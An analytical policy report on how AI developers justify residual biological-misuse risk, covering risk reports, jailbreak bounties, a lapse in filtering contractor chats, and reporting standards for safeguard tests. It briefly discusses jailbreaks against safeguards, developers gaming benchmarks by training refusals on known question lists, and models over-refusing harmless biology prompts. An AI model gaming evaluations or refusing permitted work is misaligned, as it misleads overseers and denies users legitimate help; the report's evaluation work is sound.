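Google has signed the Code, and the risk acceptance criteria that Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025 fit the Code's structure. DeepMind's critical capability levels serve as the Code's tiers, and its alert thresholds provide a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities.

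DeepMind's criteria are much weaker for a model that has reached a critical level, because its test for accepting such a model is circular. The Code requires a company to justify how its criteria make the risk acceptable, and a test that already assumes the risk is acceptable cannot do that. DeepMind would need to add an independent standard, such as a maximum probability of a mass casualty attack or a minimum time for a skilled team to defeat the safeguards.

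The Code also requires measurable tiers, but DeepMind's published levels include no figures for the attackers' resources or the scale of harm. DeepMind also published no estimate of the harm. As with OpenAI, the missing figures could be in documents that only the AI Office has seen.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own risk

Anthropic changed its argument more than the other companies did. Its Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, cover all of its models together and now generally contain the material from its 2025 safeguards report. The company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal duties, which is listed in *Voluntary commitments*.

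Anthropic's 2025 claim was about how robust its safeguards were, but its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, draws a conclusion about the risk itself. The report puts the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". For new weapons more destructive than any past example, it finds "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

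These verdicts come closer to stating residual risk than anything Anthropic published in 2025, but they do not include numbers, even though the company had announced that Risk Reports would "quantify risk". Anthropic cited Righetti's study as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks, but neither adopted nor disputed its estimates. On Righetti's central estimate, safeguards that prevented nine-tenths of the additional epidemics would leave an added risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would call this risk "very low".

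Anthropic also explained how it chooses which threats to analyse. It looks for threats that combine great potential damage with high likelihood, that AI clearly makes worse, and that seem plausible given history. It gives extra weight to threats that would come with little warning. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage for this purpose, but it did not publish them. These criteria do not set how much of each risk the company will accept.

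For that decision, Anthropic weighed risks against benefits. It concluded that its development and release of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because being a leading company lets it advise governments, support useful applications and develop safety practices that others can copy. Counting benefits is reasonable, since people accept some danger from cars and medicines because they are useful. But Anthropic did not quantify the risks or the benefits. It also wrote that the benefits may become more important to its argument if the risks rise. This test sets no fixed maximum for acceptable risk, and Anthropic, which profits from its releases, judges whether the benefits are large enough.

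Anthropic claimed in the report that the risk from known weapons would be very low, whether measured as the risk it adds to that from other developers or as the total risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. Careless competitors don't affect the second measure, so the report avoids one problem with tolerances that depend on competitors.

Anthropic's description of the attacker changed little. The report covers "individuals or small groups with limited resources" and, for new weapons, better-funded teams with expert support. It contains no estimate of the attackers' budgets or number. Anthropic acknowledged that uncertainty about attackers and their skills was one reason it could not determine how much its models would help in practice.

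Another reason is that Anthropic's main evidence of uplift came from an older model. In a two-day trial of planning a biological attack, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for people using only the internet. That is 2.53 times as high, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic set for stricter protections. The company did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, its strongest model in February, because it reserves such costly tests for weaker models that might not need the stricter protections. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, but it means Anthropic has no current measure of the danger those safeguards have to contain.

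### How the 2025 forecast held up

The February report is also the first check on Anthropic's forecast that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten. In the nine months since it introduced its classifiers, Anthropic had learned of no public universal jailbreak against them. It had raised the top reward for reporting one to $45,000, and more than 100 people took part in the bounty programme each month. The lack of known jailbreaks supports the forecast, although this evidence depends on Anthropic noticing the jailbreaks that appear.

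The evidence on private jailbreaks was less encouraging. Anthropic wrote that it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned of through the bounty and outside testers. It had also given lower priority to running stronger classifiers on past conversations, because it had not found the results useful enough. In 2025, this had been one of its ways to catch people using unreported jailbreaks. Its argument about private jailbreaks now depends more on researchers finding the same weaknesses first. Anthropic partly addressed this by noting that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also block others.

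The August 2026 Risk Report revealed a larger failure. Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its verdict on known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low".

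Anthropic had introduced the filters in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap must have been open when it wrote its February verdict. In that report, the company had promised to treat any period when its output filters were down and harmful questions were answered as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period when universal jailbreaks were available. It expected such failures to be rare. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap was less dangerous than an eleven-month public jailbreak would have been. It still shows that estimates of residual risk have to include the chance that a company fails to switch its safeguards on, which tests of how well a filter resists attack cannot detect.

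The correction also shows a problem with describing risk only in words. Anthropic admitted that the risk had been higher than it thought, but without a stated tolerance, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was unacceptable.

### What outside reviewers made of the Risk Reports

Reviewers mostly welcomed the disclosures. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) was at first sceptical of the reports but came to think the August one revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to publish. He found it a moderately positive update, provided the company was not leaving out the worst. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's August analysis of chemical and biological weapons was less formal than that of misaligned AI. Anthropic could therefore make its biological argument more explicit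 by applying methods it already uses elsewhere.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also says the Risk Reports make the company more transparent, but cautions that they rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI hopes other companies will publish similar reports, but worries that some will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic's filters are running and whether its evidence supports the rating "low".

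## What a fuller report would contain

No single proposal covers everything an outside reviewer would need in order to check a rating such as "low". The UK AI Security Institute has described the order in which a developer should build its argument, a group of researchers has written a standard for reporting test results, and GovAI has proposed ways to make companies' reports comparable.

### Requirements before evidence

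The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) divides the work into five steps.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns each rule for users, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into something the safeguards must prevent. The institute recommends adding the attackers the developer considered and any assumptions it made.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful help, some keep that person from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
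3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red teaming of single layers or the whole system, fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect the evidence or assess what the developer collected.
4. **Plan regular reassessment,** because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes down why the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them, shares this with outside reviewers and, where possible, publishes a redacted version.

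Developers should write their requirements before they see the test results, because otherwise they can choose requirements that the results satisfy. Anthropic and OpenAI both published many results in 2025, but mostly without a requirement to compare them with.

The institute's example of a requirement is too absolute to use as it stands. No safeguard prevents every user from ever getting harmful help, so developers would either fail the requirement or quietly read it as "prevent most users", which is hardly clearer than "sufficiently minimize". A checkable requirement would be, for example, that at most one in twenty science graduates with $20,000 and six months can get the help they need. Developers can't write a requirement like this without naming the attackers, though the institute only calls naming them valuable. The principles also leave out theft of the model weights, which needs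 a separate requirement, such as one of RAND's security levels.

### Borrowing from the rules for capability tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for reporting how well a model answers test questions on chemistry and biology. The researchers developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist covers what a test was for, how the developer built and graded it, which version of the model took it, how the model and human experts scored, and what the developer concluded.

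Leaving out such details can mislead a reader badly. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found a clear case in OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. On a harder version, which requires the model to pick out all the correct choices, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI was not concealing anything, since SecureBio, which made the test, recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report. But a reader of the report could easily have concluded that o3 was no more dangerous than o1.

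Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Sixteen were met in full or in part by at least one report, which suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven. In particular, no company said what result would have disproved its conclusion about its model's abilities.

STREAM does not cover red teaming, but many of its criteria have an obvious counterpart for safeguards.

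| What a developer should report about a capability test | Counterpart for a safeguard test |
|---|---|
| Which scores would show or rule out a dangerous ability | Which red teaming results would show that the safeguards are too weak |
| Who the human experts were and how they took the test | Who the red teamers were and how they compare with the expected attacker |
| The exact model version and the safeguards running | The same, for each version that customers can use |
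| The uncertainty in the scores | The range of success rates that the results allow |
| Time allowed to interpret results before release | Time allowed to fix what the red team found |
| Disagreements about what the results mean | Disagreements about whether the safeguards are good enough |

SecureBio published much of this about GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. It reported that, with the biological classifiers off, the model refused 2.1 per cent of requests about evading DNA screening before OpenAI's repair and 100 per cent after it. It also reported that it received access on 26 October, sent its first findings on 30 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. From these dates, a reader can see that OpenAI had about a week to make the first fix and very little time to act on the final report.

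Red teamers learn as they go, so a report of their results needs some details that a report of results from a set of test questions does not. It should include how many hours the red teamers spent, whether they shared their methods with each other, and whether the developer fixed weaknesses while they worked.

McCaslin and colleagues deliberately limited STREAM to assessing how well a developer reports its tests. Its larger omission is that it doesn't assess the quality of the tests or the conclusions about risk. A company could therefore follow the whole checklist, clearly show that its model is dangerous, and still release it.

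### GovAI's common standard

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti, makes seven recommendations.

A fuller report would give safeguard results on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and for harmless questions that the safeguards wrongly block. Separate results matter because an attacker can choose the weakest category. A system that blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests on average might block all of them in four categories and only 75 per cent in the fifth.

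*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, could fill this role. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the benchmark's 542 prompts as falling into three groups: a narrow set that models should refuse, a set that they should answer only for verified researchers, and ordinary biology prompts that they should answer for everyone.

Second, companies should report robustness in a standard form that covers both how easily someone can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. Both matter because a jailbreak that takes an hour to find but makes the model's answers much worse may be less dangerous than one that takes a month but doesn't affect their quality.

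The third recommendation is to assess each major way a company offers its model, because safeguards may differ across customers and platforms. A single assessment of Claude's protections, for example, would have been wrong for the contractors whose conversations Anthropic failed to filter.

Fourth, companies should specify how safeguards get stronger as a model becomes more helpful within one capability level. OpenAI's "High" class, for instance, covers models ranging from those that give novices meaningful help to those just short of enabling experts to create new threats. A safeguard that is adequate at the bottom of that range may be much too weak at the top.

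Fifth, the company would report how it reassesses its safeguards when it learns something new. Results at launch can go out of date even if no one finds a jailbreak. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and now reruns BioTIER regularly.

The last two recommendations concern researchers who need answers that the public should not get. As models become more capable, companies should create trusted access programmes for vetted scientists. Where companies relax a model's restrictions for them, they should add other oversight to compensate.

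Sudarshan and Righetti also sketch a way to combine results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. Because current tests mostly examine the model and its filters, Sudarshan and Righetti list questions that evaluators would need to answer about access controls and monitoring. The levels would serve roughly the same purpose for misuse as RAND's levels do for theft. A company could use them to claim protection against a novice, for example, without claiming it against a trained biologist.

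If safeguard levels averaged results, a strong classifier could make up for poor monitoring, and a deployment might earn a high level despite a weakness that an attacker could use. RAND avoids this by requiring each level to include every measure from the levels below it. But even well-designed safeguard levels would not set a risk tolerance, and RAND's levels do not either. None of the seven recommendations, as GovAI summarises them, is for a company to state the most risk it will accept.

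In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* applied similar ideas to reports for European regulators. It also recommended that companies evaluate the risks of trusted access and specify a response for each capability threshold, so that regulators know in advance what a company will do when a model crosses one.

### A list of contents for an invented release

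A complete list of contents can combine the attackers and requirements from the AI Security Institute, the rules for reporting tests and disagreements from STREAM, and the separate results for each way a company offers the model from GovAI. The risk tolerance and the estimate of residual risk have to come from research on risk modelling.

Attacker profiles are among the most important things a fuller report would contain. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that one model can create very different risks depending on whether the user is a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state programme, because each lacks different things. A loose description of the attacker leaves too much room for interpretation. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological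 weapons concerns "significant help" to attackers such as moderately funded teams with expert support. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 did not reach this threshold, but acknowledged that the wording, taken at face value, already fitted that model and many others.

The table fills in the list for a hypothetical release, with an invented developer, model and numbers. Each risk is the number of percentage points the model adds to the annual chance of the harm.

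| Item | Entry for the invented release |
|---|---|
| Harm covered | An epidemic from a known pathogen that kills more than 1,000 people |
| Novice attacker | Science graduate with no training in biology, $20,000, six months, a public account and jailbreaks found online; 20 serious attempts a year |
| Expert attacker | Biologist with a doctorate, $100,000, a year, a public account and a hired jailbreaker; two serious attempts a year |
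| Risk tolerance | At most 0.1 points, judged by the central estimate |
| Risk without safeguards | 0.4 points from novices and 0.2 from experts |
| Test results for each attacker | In four weeks, 2 of 40 testers playing novices and 6 of 20 playing experts got the help they needed |
| Residual risk for each way of getting the model | Public app and API, 0.08; vetted researchers, 0.005; stolen weights, 0.005; partner companies' clouds, 0.05 |
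| Harmless biology questions blocked | 4 per cent for the public, 1 per cent for vetted researchers |
| Decision | Release to the public and vetted researchers, for a total of 0.09 points (range 0.02 to 0.4); hold back the cloud version |
| Conditions that would reverse it | In a quarterly retest, 4 of 40 novices or 8 of 20 experts succeed; or a filter fails for more than a day. The developer then switches off detailed answers on virology |
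| Who checked it | An outside evaluator, which repeated the tests and also had a version without safeguards |
| Disagreement | The evaluator thought 40 novice attempts a year just as plausible as 20 |

The figure for the public app and API comes from the tests. If 5 per cent of novices get past the safeguards, 5 per cent of their 0.4 points remains, or 0.02. If 30 per cent of experts do, 30 per cent of their 0.2 points remains, or 0.06. This assumes that the successful testers got as much help as an unguarded model would give, and that the others got none. Experts account for three-quarters of the remaining risk, although they make only a tenth as many attempts as novices. A company that tested its safeguards only against novices would have reported a remaining risk of 0.02 points, a fifth of its limit.

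The developer also uses the tolerance to make its other decisions. It holds back the cloud version, where it cannot watch accounts for patterns of misuse, because adding that version would raise the total to 0.14 points, above the tolerance. If four novices succeeded in a retest instead of two, the total would reach 0.11, also above the tolerance, so four successes trigger a response.

People could still dispute this report, and much of its value is that someone who disagrees with the decision could point to the entry they think is wrong. Nobody could do that with "sufficiently minimize". For example, the evaluator's higher guess about the number of novices would also put the total at 0.11, so the release depends on whether 20 or 40 people a year make a serious attempt. The testers had only four weeks, far less than the months attackers have. The top of the range is four times the limit,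 so the release would fail if the developer had to meet the limit there.

### Gaming, cost and blocked research

A company that publishes a target has a reason to meet it without reducing the risk. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and AI companies that tried several variants of a model to get a better score on a benchmark. A developer could train its model to refuse the questions on a known list without training it to refuse similar ones.

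Companies can guard against gaming by keeping most test questions private and letting outsiders choose their own attacks. Before it sees the results, a company should also fix the conditions that would reverse its decision. STREAM asks developers to disclose whether they registered such conditions in advance. Gaming is a stronger objection to benchmark scores than to a risk tolerance, because a developer cannot train a model to meet a limit on deaths. A developer can still choose inputs that lower its risk estimate, which is a reason to publish those inputs.

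Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. If the 60 testers in the invented release worked 40 hours a week for four weeks at $50 an hour, the test would cost $480,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI but possibly not for a start-up. In 2024, Abbate and Lekas objected on behalf of a software industry trade association that draft US guidance about misuse treated models as too uniform. They argued that the risk depends on how open a model is, who can use it and for what, and that the guidance should label as aspirational any recommendations that developers could not yet carry out.

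Companies can meet much of this objection by matching the length of a report to the danger the model poses. A developer whose model clearly lacks dangerous abilities needs to show only that. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which covers models used in-house, proposes that a developer with several similar models report on the riskiest and explain why the argument covers the rest. It reserves the most thorough reports for large jumps in ability, and suggests that industry bodies or regulators supply standard templates. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. For such a model, the cost of a full report is a reason to share testing or seek outside funding rather than to accept weaker evidence.

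Biologists worry that a company under pressure to publish low risk figures could get them by refusing more questions, including legitimate ones. Models already refuse some legitimate questions. In SecureBio's tracking between October and November 2026, one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of BioTIER's harmless prompts before its rate rose to 57 per cent in early November. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) argues that a test of safeguards has to measure both the useful performance they preserve and the legitimate access they restrict.

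Reporting scores on both dangerous and harmless prompts makes over-blocking easier to see and criticise. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score on the dangerous prompts and zero on the harmless ones. Trusted access can further reduce the conflict between blocking dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. But it needs its own line in the list because it gives attackers another route: they may steal a researcher's account or pass the vetting.

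### What to publish and what to hold back

The companies' main reason for secrecy in 2025 was that details could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold successful jailbreaks and unrepaired weaknesses, but not a risk tolerance or an attacker's assumed budget. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, but gave the unredacted transcripts only to the affected companies.

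Most items can therefore appear in two versions.

| Item | Safe to publish | For a regulator or outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Its kind and size | The pathogens and methods of most concern |
| Attackers | Skill, budget, time, access and rough number | The steps at which they usually fail |
| Tolerance | All of it | Nothing further |
| Tests | Who the testers were, their hours and success rates | Test questions, successful jailbreaks and unrepaired weaknesses |
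| Residual risk | The total, its range and the main assumptions | The estimate for each step of an attack |
| Ways of getting the model | The safeguards on each, and results once repairs are finished | Results that reveal a route which is still weak |
| Reversal conditions | The main triggers and the promised response | Detection limits that an attacker could stay below |
| Checking | Who checked, what they had access to and any disagreement | Their full findings |

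The hardest decision is whether to publish the results for each route. Customers and critics need them, but attackers could use them to find a weak route. A company can publish the results once it has repaired the weak route, or closed it if it cannot be repaired soon. If the company does neither, it should tell the regulator why.

The confidential half benefits the public only if someone competent reads it and can publicly say so. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the published report. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training to measure what an attacker would gain by defeating those safeguards. It has published reports independently of the developers.

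Without an established route for confidential findings, doubts about safeguards may reach officials haphazardly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, people raised concerns about the strength of its safeguards through informal channels, and government officials improvised.

Some failures are also hard to find by reading documents or attacking the public product. GovAI's publication page for *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists a September 2026 paper proposing "embedded assessments" for risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic was one such risk.
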